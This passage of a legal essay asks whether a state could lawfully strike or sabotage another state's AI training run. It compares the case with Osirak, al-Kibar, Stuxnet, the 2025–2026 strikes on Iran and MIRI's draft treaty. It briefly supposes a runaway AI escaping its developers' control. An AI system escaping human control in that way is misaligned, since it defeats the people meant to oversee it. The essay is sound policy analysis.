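Neither witness was neutral, because France had sold Iraq the reactor and Eklund was defending his agency's work. Eklund admitted that a reactor with such a blanket might produce up to 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Iraq could therefore have misused the reactor, and the dispute was over whether anybody would notice in time to stop it. The inspectors were better placed than Israel to judge that, although they had an interest in the answer.

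Israel also weakened its case with errors. It claimed that Saddam Hussein had said the reactor was meant for use against Israel, but it had taken his words out of context. Researchers for the US Congress found the same fault in several other quotations from Iraqi officials, and could not find some of them at all. The Washington Post counted at least six claims by the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, that were wrong, misleading, or disputed by French or American officials.

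Israel's suspicions had some basis, however. Blum quoted an unnamed IAEA source who had told the New York Times that many people at the agency thought Iraq probably meant to make nuclear weapons one day. This supports Israel's view of Iraq's long-term intentions, but it does not suggest that an Iraqi attack was imminent.

### How other governments answered the legal argument

Many governments said only that the reactor was peaceful. Others also addressed Israel's claim of self-defence, and all of these rejected it, for different reasons.

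Britain and Sierra Leone applied the Caroline test. The British ambassador, Anthony Parsons, told the UN Security Council that there had been "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defense", and denied that his government was privately relieved by the raid. Sierra Leone called the plea of self-defence "untenable where no armed attack has taken place or is imminent". Uganda added that Israel had planned and rehearsed the raid for months, which did not fit a claim that it had no moment for deliberation. The months of planning do show that Israel had time to try something else, but Uganda's point is weaker than it looks, since a careful government plans for emergencies that may never come.

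Mexico's ambassador, then the Council's president, took the stricter view that no state could invoke self-defence unless an armed attack had taken place, and China later told the General Assembly much the same. If they were right, no evidence about the reactor could have justified Israel's strike as self-defence, and even a captured plan of attack would not entitle State A to act in self-defence on day 60.

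The United States condemned the raid on narrower grounds. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, told the UN Security Council that Israel had not exhausted diplomatic means. She also quoted President Reagan's remark that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". Japan thought Israel should have taken its suspicions to the IAEA. Neither government explained what a state may do when diplomacy has failed, as Israel said it had.

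Governments agreed much more widely that Israel could not claim preventive self-defence. Sweden warned that Israel's argument would stretch the right "almost limitlessly to include all conceivable future dangers, subjectively defined". The European Community rejected the view that Article 51 allows a state to strike what it merely alleges is a hostile neighbour's weapons programme. China said that Israel's logic would let it bomb any factory or reactor it imagined to be working against it. Ireland told the UN Security Council that it was deeply worried by Israel's claim that it had a right to carry out such a strike again.

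### The resolutions

All fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 487* (1981) on 19 June. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter, told Israel not to repeat it or threaten to, and called it a serious threat to the whole system of nuclear inspections. It recognised the right of all states to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, asked Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress.

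The resolution does not mention Article 51 or self-defence. It imposes no sanctions and does not call the raid aggression, though dozens of governments had used that word. Kirkpatrick said that the United States would have accepted nothing "unfairly punitive" to Israel. Uganda wanted a stronger text but voted for this one, partly because Iraq found it acceptable.

The General Assembly went further on 13 November. In Resolution 36/27 it condemned Israeli "aggression", called on all states to stop supplying Israel with arms and asked the Security Council to take enforcement action. The resolution passed by 109 votes to 2 (Israel and the United States), with 34 abstentions. The United States had voted for Resolution 487 five months earlier, and the Assembly's text contained the sort of punitive measures that Washington had resisted in the Council, so its vote against does not show that it now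 thought the raid lawful.

### What the precedent proves

The Council must have rejected Israel's plea, because lawful self-defence does not violate the Charter. But it gave no reasons, so lawyers have to look for them in the speeches. Israel may have lost only because it could not prove that Iraq was building a bomb, but Ruys thinks this explanation is incomplete, because Israel had openly asked governments to widen the right of self-defence for the nuclear age and they had refused. He concludes that concern about another state's attempts to get nuclear weapons cannot by itself create a right of self-defence. In a 2003 article that defended the invasion of Iraq on other grounds, the State Department lawyer William Taft similarly wrote that a state may not strike another just because the other "might someday develop an ability and desire to attack it".

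The debates are much less conclusive about whether a state may strike first when an attack is truly imminent. Ruys sees in them "a crack in states' opinio juris" (what states believe the law to be). Britain and Sierra Leone seemed to accept a right to act against an imminent attack, while China and Mexico denied it. Other governments may have ignored the question because nobody could call an Iraqi attack imminent. Christopher Greenwood has cited the episode as support for the right, but Ruys doubts that a raid everybody condemned can support any right to strike first. Writing in 2018, before the strikes on Iran, Ruys accepts that governments and scholars have moved towards Greenwood's view since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

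State A has better evidence than Israel had, if its captured plan is genuine. Israel could point to Iraq's hostility and to a reactor that might one day help to make a weapon, while State A's plan names a target and a date. That might have persuaded a government applying the Caroline test in 1981, though only in the last few days before the planned attack. Without the plan, State A would be making the same argument as Israel.

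### Scholars who defended the raid

Few scholars thought the raid lawful, and those who did disagreed on why. Neil Kaplan accepted Israel's claim of self-defence. He admitted that a nuclear attack was not imminent, but thought Israel could plausibly have believed that Iraq was making bombs at Osirak and meant to use them. Because such an attack could have ended Israel's existence, he thought it was enough for self-defence that Israel had destroyed only the source of the threat.

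Matt Nydell accepted most of Kaplan's facts but reached the opposite conclusion. He thought Israel credibly believed Iraq was seeking a bomb and had no reasonable hope of stopping it peacefully. But he found that Israel had acted to keep Iraq from gaining political and military power in the future, not to stop an attack. The same objection would apply to a government that bombed a data centre because it feared falling behind. Kaplan's approach also lets the size of the feared harm replace proof that the harm is coming, as the expected-harm argument for necessity does.

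Anthony D'Amato, an American law professor, rejected the self-defence plea but still defended the raid. In 1983 he argued that it did not breach Article 2(4), because Iraq lost neither territory nor political independence. Belgium made a similar argument over Kosovo. Both arguments are weak because most lawyers read the article as banning even small and temporary uses of force. D'Amato also thought that Israel owed Iraq compensation for the reactor and the four deaths. States do not usually owe compensation for lawful acts, so this view brings his position close to a plea of necessity.

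He later argued instead that Israel had acted as "a proxy for the international community". This argument would appeal to a state that bombed a training run to save humanity, but Ruys cannot see what basis it has in existing law. It also fits badly with the reaction in 1981. Blum claimed that several governments were sleeping more easily after the raid, but none of them said so, and the bodies that could speak for the international community condemned Israel. State A would have a better claim to act for other governments if they had asked it to beforehand.

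Yoram Dinstein, who supports interceptive self-defence, did not think that self-defence covered the raid. He justified it instead by the formal state of war between Israel and Iraq, which had never made peace after 1948. Critics replied that the Charter's ban on force has no exception for a formal state of war, and that the lack of a peace treaty does not suspend the ban between states that are not fighting. Israel had rejected a similar argument in 1951, when Egypt claimed wartime rights over shipping in the Suez Canal. Dinstein's theory would also have entitled Iraq to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona. It could help State A only if State A were already at war with State B.

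### Did the raid slow Iraq down?

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some writers took this as proof that Israel had been right. Louis René Beres and Yoash Tsiddon-Chatto wrote in 1995 that without the raid, Iraqi forces might have had atomic warheads in that war.

Other scholars think the raid made Arab governments keener to have nuclear weapons. Fischer observed that Saddam Hussein did not call for help for Arab states to acquire them until after Israel had bombed Osirak. The programme that the inspectors uncovered did not depend on the destroyed reactor, because Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium at undeclared sites, partly with large electromagnets.

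Both sides may be partly right, since the raid removed one route to a bomb and may also have persuaded Iraq to spend more on a hidden one. Whether Israel gained time depends on how quickly Iraq could have obtained plutonium from Osirak while French technicians and IAEA inspectors were watching, and nobody can know that. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash programme to make a bomb from the uranium fuel of its inspected research reactors, which was close to what Blum had feared. But that uranium was still there because the raid had destroyed the Osirak reactor but not its fuel.

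These discoveries cannot make the raid lawful in hindsight, because they do not show that an attack was imminent in June 1981. They are more relevant to whether force would achieve anything against AI. Inspectors visited Osirak but never saw the secret sites, which gives some support to the worry that a strike would lead State B to continue its project in secret.

### Osirak and the training run

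A reactor and a data centre can both serve peaceful and military purposes. The Council upheld the right to develop nuclear technology peacefully in Resolution 487, and State B would claim the same freedom for AI. But to make bombs with Osirak, Iraq would have had to do physical work that inspectors could look for, such as removing fuel or packing uranium around the core. State B's company could hand a finished model to the defence ministry by copying a file. State A's suspicion would therefore be harder to dispel than Israel's, and much harder to prove.

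Israel and State A would both argue that their last good chance to act was about to pass. State A's argument is stronger on timing, because the captured plan sets the attack for thirty days after training ends, whereas Israel feared an attack at least four years away. But Israel could also say that raiding the reactor later, once it was radioactive, would kill thousands of people in Baghdad. State A would lack that reason for striking early, because a data centre doesn't become radioactive when training ends, and bombing it on day 119 would probably kill no more people than bombing it on day 60.

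The intelligence would be contested in both cases. Israel's experience suggests that State A should present a few documents that others can check, and leave out boasts by State B's officials and anything it has not verified. Critics who found false claims in Begin's argument had less reason to trust the accurate ones.

Israel had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most governments believed that it had nuclear weapons. Owning them does not take away a state's right of self-defence, but governments plainly held them against Israel. When Israel proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone for the Middle East, Uganda compared it to an armed bandit who takes a courtroom hostage and then lectures everyone on obeying the law. State A would face the same reaction if it were training a similar model, and that training would also damage any plea of necessity.

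In 1981, several governments saw the raid as an attempt to keep poorer countries from mastering advanced technology. Uganda warned that if the raid went unpunished, the third world would face "permanent" scientific and technological underdevelopment. Mexico's ambassador thought the raid was meant to preserve inequality. Governments without leading AI companies might see a strike on State B the same way, especially if the attacker had most of the world's advanced chips.

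Another legally important difference is that no body like the IAEA has the right to enter State B's data centre and report to the Security Council. In 1981 Eklund could tell the Council that no uranium was missing, which badly damaged Israel's case. State A would not face a witness with that authority, but it would not have one on its side either. Because State A bears the burden of proof, the lack of such a witness would hurt it more than State B. The lack of inspectors would help State A when governments asked what else it could have done, because nobody could tell it to take its suspicions to them, as Japan told Israel. It could still go to the Security Council.

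State B also has no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to break. On balance this favours State B, because State A has no treaty breach to complain of. But State B lacks an argument that helped Iraq, which could point to years of accepting inspections. Margaret Thatcher, then the British prime minister, called it a tragedy that neither the treaty nor the inspections had protected Iraq.

The largest difference is that a runaway AI system could do harm without anybody deciding to attack. Ruys argues that governments want nuclear weapons mainly to deter others and improve their position, because using them first would invite massive retaliation. Iraq might have built a bomb and never used it. Deterrence would work against State B's leaders if they planned to use the model themselves, but not against a system that had escaped their control. State A could therefore say that waiting is more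 dangerous than it was in 1981, because State B's leaders could not call off the harm by changing their minds.

But the same difference leaves State A without an attacker, so it cannot plead self-defence and must rely on necessity. The debates of 1981 give little direct guidance on that plea, because Israel relied on self-defence. Even so, the governments that condemned Israel mostly objected to one state judging a future danger for itself and bombing another based on that judgement. They would have the same objection if State A justified its strike as necessity.

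## Later strikes on nuclear programmes: Syria, Stuxnet and Iran

In 1981 every government that addressed Israel's claim that the Osirak raid was self-defence rejected it. Since then Israel has bombed a reactor in Syria, malware has wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's nuclear sites in two successive years. The Security Council has condemned none of these operations. State A's lawyers would therefore argue that governments have loosened the rule they applied in 1981.

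### Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Seven months later the United States published intelligence that the building had been a reactor, built with North Korean help and almost ready to run. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and the agency's board reported Syria to the Security Council.

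Israel offered no legal justification. It did not send the Council the report that Article 51 requires, and it officially admitted the raid only in 2018. Syria complained to the UN that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but said they had done no damage. It then cleared the site and put up another building there. North Korea condemned the raid, but hardly any other government protested. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, objected that Israel had bombed the site before his inspectors could check it.

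Governments reacted far more quietly in 2007 than in 1981, but their silence does not clearly show that they accepted the strike as lawful. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law, a failure to react can show that states accept a practice as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Neither condition was clearly met in 2007. Most governments did not know what Israel had hit, and Syria itself denied that it was anything important. Some governments may have been relieved, or unwilling to quarrel with Israel on behalf of a government they disliked.

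Israel also made no legal claim for other states to accept or reject. In the Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ said that a state's reliance on a new exception to the ban on force might help to change custom if other states shared its view. Without such a claim, Israel's strike could not change custom in this way. The court also said that a state's failure to report to the Security Council may suggest that the state itself doubted that it was acting in self-defence.

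State A could learn from al-Kibar that a secret strike might escape condemnation, especially if State B had its own reasons for hiding the data centre. But State A could not cite al-Kibar as authority for a right to strike, because no government described such a right.

### Stuxnet

In June 2010 a security company in Belarus found a computer worm, later named Stuxnet, written to sabotage industrial equipment. It had taken over the controllers that set the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz, in central Iran, which enrich uranium by spinning it. The worm drove them too fast and then too slowly while the operators' screens displayed recordings of normal readings. It probably wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had jointly built the worm, but neither government has officially claimed it or offered a legal ground for it.

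The first edition of the Tallinn Manual (2013) records agreement that Stuxnet was a use of force, because it physically destroyed equipment, but disagreement about whether it was also an armed attack. Some contributors thought the destruction was enough. The argument against this is that Stuxnet hurt nobody and Iran could replace the machines, though the ICJ did not rule out that mining one warship could be an armed attack.

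In 2012 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said that cyber activities causing death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as a use of force. The United States also holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, so an American lawyer would find it hard to deny that Iran could have answered Stuxnet with force. That may be one reason nobody has admitted to the attack.

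In practice, Iran would have gained little from calling Stuxnet an armed attack. By the time its engineers understood what had happened, the damage was done, and a military strike months later would have looked like retaliation. Iran also could not prove who was responsible. Its president admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, but he did not take the matter further. Iran later complained more openly about suspected sabotage. According to Crisis Group, which monitors conflicts, Iran's UN envoy told the Security Council that Israel had attacked nuclear sites "beyond any doubt" and reserved Iran's right of self-defence.

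The saboteurs could have defended Stuxnet as a countermeasure to a prior wrong, because Iran was defying binding Security Council resolutions that required it to stop enriching uranium. But a countermeasure may not involve force, and if the Tallinn experts were right, Stuxnet did. Anticipatory self-defence would have been even harder to argue, because no Iranian nuclear attack was near. State A could not point to a similar wrong, because no Security Council resolution forbids State B's training run.

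Stuxnet is the nearest precedent for corrupting a training run, and Corn and Jensen discuss it in their paper on sabotaging Chinese AI. State A's operation would usually be milder, because it would spoil files and waste computing time without breaking machines. It would be just as deniable, since training runs often fail by accident. But Stuxnet spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Natanz, though it lay dormant on most of them. State A's malware might likewise spread from the target company to other laboratories that use the same training software, including some in friendly countries.

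Other governments' silence about Stuxnet is as ambiguous as their silence about al-Kibar. They may not have considered the operation a use of force, or they may have wanted to keep the same option for themselves. Neither explanation suggests that they thought the law allowed a state to destroy another's equipment because it feared what the equipment would produce. If State A's operation became public, State A would have to offer a justification, which the makers of Stuxnet never did.

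### Israel and the United States strike Iran, June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and missile sites and killed several of the scientists involved. This time it gave reasons. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, Danny Danon passed on a statement by the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar. The statement described an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear weapon and missile programmes, and called the operation a last resort after diplomacy had failed. Sa'ar said that intelligence showed Iran was secretly speeding up its work on a bomb, and that Iran planned to produce 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years.

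Sa'ar also used the language of the last-window test, writing that June 2025 was the "last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". But the test as Schmitt and Brandis state it concerns the last chance to stop an armed attack. A state may acquire a weapon long before it attacks, or never use it at all, so the last chance to stop the acquisition may not be the last chance to stop an attack. State A would also be substituting acquisition for attack if it said that day 119 was its last chance to stop State B from having the model.

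The IAEA's findings helped both sides. The day before the attack, its board of governors declared Iran in breach of its obligations to the inspectors, a finding that Sa'ar cited. The agency had also reported that Iran held a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. But a few days into the war Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Israel had much better evidence than in 1981, when inspectors had found no uranium missing, but it was evidence of a capability and of broken promises, neither of which amounts to an armed attack.

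Sa'ar also argued that Israel was already fighting Iran. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, and armed groups it supports had attacked Israel for years. He wrote that Iran had been "substantially involved" in those groups' attacks. His wording echoes the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, under which a state commits aggression if it sends armed bands to carry out grave attacks or is substantially involved in them. Israel's ambassador to the UN in Geneva concluded in the lawyers' journal JUSTICE that Israel was not starting a war, so it needed to obey only the rules on how to fight one.

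On that view, a government that has once been in an armed conflict could attack its enemy at any later time without showing a new need for force. The ICJ, by contrast, examined the necessity of each American operation separately in the Oil Platforms case, although warships and tankers had been under fire in the Gulf for years. Israel's claim of a continuing attack is nevertheless stronger than Dinstein's defence of the Osirak raid, because Israel and Iran had exchanged fire in 2024. The claim does not help State A, which has never exchanged fire with State B.

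The United States joined in on 22 June, when it struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. At the Security Council, Dorothy Shea invoked collective self-defence on Israel's behalf (*Remarks by Ambassador Dorothy Shea at a UNSC Briefing*). She followed with a formal report, the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025). She said that the strikes had targeted only Iran's nuclear programme, that peaceful measures were exhausted, and that Iran's long record made the threat from "a potential nuclear device" uniquely grave. The letter does not use the word "imminent" or mention a request from Israel, which the ICJ requires for collective self-defence, although Shea said the two governments had coordinated closely.

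In the subtitle of Just Security's *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran*, a lawyer who used to help write such letters compared this one to lipstick on a pig. Iran's Mission to the UN (2025) replied to the letter that the world had repeatedly rejected a "pre-emptive war doctrine", and cited Resolution 487, in which the Security Council condemned the Osirak raid. Iran overstated its case by claiming that the ICJ had consistently ruled on force against future threats, because the court has left open whether a state may act against an imminent attack.

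Most lawyers who wrote about the strikes thought them unlawful. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) accepts that a state may defend itself against an imminent attack but finds no justification for Israel's operation. The signatories of a joint statement on Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law site, also thought the strikes unlawful and added that attacking nuclear sites under international inspection broke separate rules. Among the minority, Michael Schmitt was open to treating Israel's operation as lawful anticipatory self-defence. The Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen thought the operation failed the test of imminence but justified it as part of the wider war with Iran's allies.

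Governments responded far more cautiously than in 1981. Days after Israel's first strikes, the G7 leaders affirmed its right to defend itself, according to Outlook India. This came closest to endorsing Israel's plea, but Iranian missiles were hitting Israeli cities by then, so the leaders may have meant defence against those. After the American strikes, OPB's *World reacts to U.S. strikes on Iran with alarm, caution* (2025) reported that Britain's prime minister spoke of alleviating a threat, France called for restraint and Germany told Iran to negotiate. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, condemned the use of force. Iraq condemned the American strikes, while Saudi Arabia, which had condemned Israel's, expressed only "deep concern" about them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In July the BRICS group, which includes China, India, Russia and Brazil, called the strikes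 a violation of international law without naming who had carried them out.

### The war that began in February 2026

The second attack, on 28 February 2026, was much larger. The United States and Israel struck about 20 Iranian cities and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iranian media reported that one strike hit a girls' school and killed at least 85 people. American and Iranian negotiators had just finished a third round of indirect talks, and mediators were preparing another in Vienna.

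In the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz called the war the latest stage of an ongoing conflict. He said that any analysis of imminence must consider decades of Iranian conduct, starting with the seizure of the American embassy in 1979, and that diplomacy had again failed. He did not describe a planned Iranian attack. He also listed the free flow of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz among the war's aims. But Iran closed the strait only after the US attack had begun, as The National's *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres* (2026) notes, so the closure cannot show that the attack was necessary.

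Israel's letter, as summarised in *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026), relied more directly on a closing window for action. It said that without immediate action Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities would soon grow beyond the reach of any effective defence. Danon had been blunter on the first day, describing preventive force when he told the Council, "We are stopping extremism before it becomes extreme" (Dawn, *‘You are not our enemy’*, 2026).

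American officials did not agree on a justification. President Trump said that Iran had been about to attack first, but the White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, suggested that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then have hit American forces, though he later retreated from this. By this argument, a government could gain a right to use force because its ally was about to use force unlawfully. In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, issued a fuller justification based on individual and collective self-defence, calling the campaign "well within the recognised contours of international law" (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026).

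Few independent lawyers agreed. Shortly before the war, even Schmitt wrote with two colleagues that no justification like the one he had considered in 2025 now existed. Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that there was no imminent Iranian attack "even on the broadest possible understanding of imminence". Shany and Cohen also changed their minds. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), they reasoned that the threat was less pressing because ceasefires had since calmed the fighting and the 2025 strikes had set back the nuclear programme. The earlier bombing thus weakened the legal case for bombing again, and State A would face the same difficulty if it struck a data centre it had already damaged.

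### How other governments answered in 2026

The Council met on the day of the attack. According to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*, Pakistan condemned the attack, China condemned the use of force, and Russia said the IAEA had never reported a weapons programme. Colombia's ambassador objected to the doctrine itself and warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defence. Greece, Latvia, Denmark and Britain criticised Iran without saying whether the attack was lawful. So did Bahrain, speaking for the Gulf states that Iranian missiles had just hit.

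Nearly two weeks later the Council passed Resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It condemned Iran's attacks on seven neighbouring countries and did not address the attack on Iran. Russia then proposed a text that urged de-escalation and did not name any party. Four members voted for it, two voted against and nine abstained, which was too little support to pass even without a veto.

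The resolution is poor evidence that the Council approved of the original attack. Liberia voted for it, speaking also for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Somalia, but its ambassador said that the Council must not endorse readings of Article 51 that went beyond the Charter's core principles. The United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2817 (2026) Condemning Iran’s ‘Egregious Attacks’ against Neighbours* (2026) records his statement. The vote also shows that a state in State B's position can lose the Council's sympathy by retaliating against third countries, even if it was attacked first.

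Outside the Council, Canada and Australia came closest to approving an attack on a nuclear programme. Both said they supported the United States in acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon, but the sentences Rebecca Hamilton quotes in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) mention neither self-defence nor Article 51. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect and that this was no time to lecture allies. Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with the norms but thought it justified for global security. Spain condemned it, Italy came to reject its legality, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

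The war has not ended. In June the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to settle the nuclear question (Al-Monitor, *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026), but it expired in August without a settlement. On 1 December Trump said that he no longer needed an agreement and would keep up the naval blockade of Iran (CBS News, *Live Updates*). Guterres said the same day that the attack was a "clear miscalculation" and should not have taken place. In September, 11 Security Council members supported an American proposal to extend the monitoring of sanctions on Iran, but Russia and China vetoed it (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

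### Has the rule changed?

All fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned Israel in 1981 for bombing Iraq's reactor. In 2026 the United States was one of the attackers. It had a veto, and many of the governments that kept quiet depended on it for their defence. Iran was also less sympathetic than Iraq had been. Inspectors' reports on Iran were worse, it had fired missiles at Israel in 2024, and weeks before the war its security forces had killed thousands of protesters.

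Shany and Cohen think that fear of Washington does not fully explain these reactions. They suggest that many governments saw the operation as "illegal but legitimate", as some had seen NATO's bombing over Kosovo, because they thought the cause good and the Council paralysed. They also consider whether states facing destruction might claim a right of self-preservation outside the ordinary rules, though the idea troubles them. Such a right would help State A, which needs one that does not depend on an attacker.

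Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) replied within days. It accepts that states often make new custom by breaking the old rule, but points out that the breach must put forward a new rule for everybody. The United States and Israel had named no right that they would allow their enemies to use. It adds that the supportive governments were either too weak to object or too attracted by the likely outcome, and would probably reject the same standard in reverse. If Canada would not accept that Iran could bomb an American weapons laboratory because it thought a last window was closing, Canada's statement is better evidence of its view of Iran than of its view of the law.

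The reply is more convincing, because the ICJ held in the Nicaragua judgment that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within that rule, whether or not the exception covers the conduct. Both attackers appealed to Article 51 and claimed that force was necessary and a last resort. Merz and the Belgian minister said, more or less, that other things mattered more than the law, but they did not say that the law had changed.

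The Charter is also a treaty, and later practice can settle its meaning only if it shows that the parties agree. Spain, China, Russia, Colombia and the three African members of the Council do not agree with the attackers. If the ban on aggression is peremptory, only a new peremptory rule could change it.

State A's lawyers could still fairly say that states now face less political backlash for striking a dangerous programme. The phrase "last window of opportunity" now appears in an official letter to the Security Council, and no resolution has rejected it. Several governments have publicly supported using force to stop a particular state from getting a particular weapon. If other states made the same argument over the next decade, and governments accepted it from their rivals as well as their friends, the rule might change.

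But nobody in these four episodes claimed that a dangerous programme alone justified force. Israel came closest when it spoke of a last window, but it still relied on missiles already fired, allied militias and declared plans to destroy Israel. The United States added the embassy hostages, the bombing of its barracks and more than a hundred attacks on its forces. Governments usually leave out material they think their case does not need. State A has no such history with State B, so if it relied on the training run alone, it would be claiming more than either government did in 2025 or 2026.

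The episodes also do not suggest that the method works well. Inspectors have been unable to enter the bombed enrichment sites for more than sixteen months, and they cannot say what has become of the 440.9 kilograms of 60 per cent enriched uranium they last located there. The IAEA estimates that this would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Grossi told the Council in October that he had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants. But Khaleej Times' *Insight — Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) reports that Western officials think much of the uranium lies deep inside a fortified mountain near Natanz, and that one said the war had "worsened the nuclear problem rather than solving it". A trained model would be easier to hide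 than uranium, because its weights fit on a few disks.

Iran now refuses to let the inspectors back until the war is over. A deputy foreign minister suggested that the inspectors probably wanted to see how well the American bombs had worked, and a senior member of parliament has called leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty a serious national demand. State B would notice that Iran had let inspectors into its enrichment plants for years and that its enemies bombed those plants anyway. If State A later asked to inspect the data centre, State B might suspect State A of choosing targets.

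## A draft AI treaty that would permit pre-emptive action

MIRI has drafted a treaty that would allow attacks on AI projects. The governments that attacked nuclear programmes had no treaty that allowed them to do so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the draft's fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They call the text an illustrative example and accept that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

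Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone building superintelligence until people could do it safely, which might take decades. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, monitor those above 10²², and move any cluster of chips worth more than about half a million dollars into monitored buildings. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring and inspections. An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would oversee it and act by consensus. Article XII allows members to enforce the ban through "Protective Actions".

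### What Article XII permits

The draft treaty cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the speed and scale of the danger may require "pre-emptive actions". A member may act if it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at superintelligence. The law of self-defence requires an armed attack to be imminent. Under the draft, it is enough that a project is about to start, so a member could bomb a data centre before any training had begun.

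The member would not have to prove that anybody meant to build superintelligence, because Article II presumes that aim whenever unauthorised development exceeds the limits. The limits are low. By the authors' own figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. That uncertainty justifies caution in setting the limit, but it gives little reason to presume that a developer who exceeds it intends to build superintelligence.

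The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware, so all of State A's options would probably qualify. These actions "should be" a last resort, after trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The draft does not define those situations, and a government that saw a training run nearing completion would nearly always call the situation time-sensitive.

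The acting state must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Humanitarian law is stricter, since its ban on excessive civilian harm has no exception for mission requirements. The state may not use the action as a pretext for regime change or occupy territory permanently. It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and when it will stop. It may delay this statement until security permits, whereas Article 51 requires an immediate report to the Security Council. The action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the other side has verifiably given up its chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed.

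The other members agree that a "measured" action is not provocative, that they will not respond to it with reprisals or sanctions, and that an action meeting the treaty's requirements is neither aggression nor a justification for force. A member that lost a data centre to such an action would probably dispute that it was measured.

The Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If not, the Council can demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. Because the Council acts by consensus, it probably could not find against the United States or China without that country's vote. An earlier version, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have made the Council report to a conference of all the parties, but the later draft omits this.

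Under the draft treaty, members do not need approval before taking pre-emptive action. A member may bomb a suspected site on its own judgement, although inspectors need the Council's agreement to make a short-notice visit to the same site.

### Consent given in advance

Consent would be a better legal basis than self-defence for using the clause against another member. A state may invite foreign troops in, and it cannot complain of what they do within the limits of its consent. If State B had joined the coalition, State A could argue that State B had agreed to let other members destroy prohibited hardware.

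Consent to force usually comes from a government that wants help. In *Intervention by Invitation*, Nolte (2011) writes that lawyers mostly use that phrase for foreign troops who intervene in an internal armed conflict. Under Article XII, however, foreign forces would attack the state that had consented, perhaps years earlier and under different leaders, over its current government's objections.

Many lawyers distrust consent given long in advance, even where a government wants help. The Institut de Droit International's *Military assistance on request* (2011), a resolution by a private body of jurists, requires a specific request for each operation, even if a treaty provides for assistance. It also lets the requesting state withdraw its consent at any time. If the same rule applied to Article XII, State B could cancel its consent by telling State A to stay away.

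State A would answer that a right to enforce the treaty is useless if the state that breaks the treaty can cancel that right. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that the Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops at any time, without formalities. But the Congo had not given that consent as a binding treaty commitment, so the ruling does not settle whether State B could revoke its promise while still a party to the treaty.

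States have tried clauses of this kind before. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, it signed a Treaty of Guarantee with Greece, Turkey and Britain. If someone breached the treaty and the three guarantors could not agree on joint action, Article IV let each act alone "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created. In July 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government, Turkey invaded, citing Article IV. In August it launched a second offensive and took more than a third of the island, where its troops remain.

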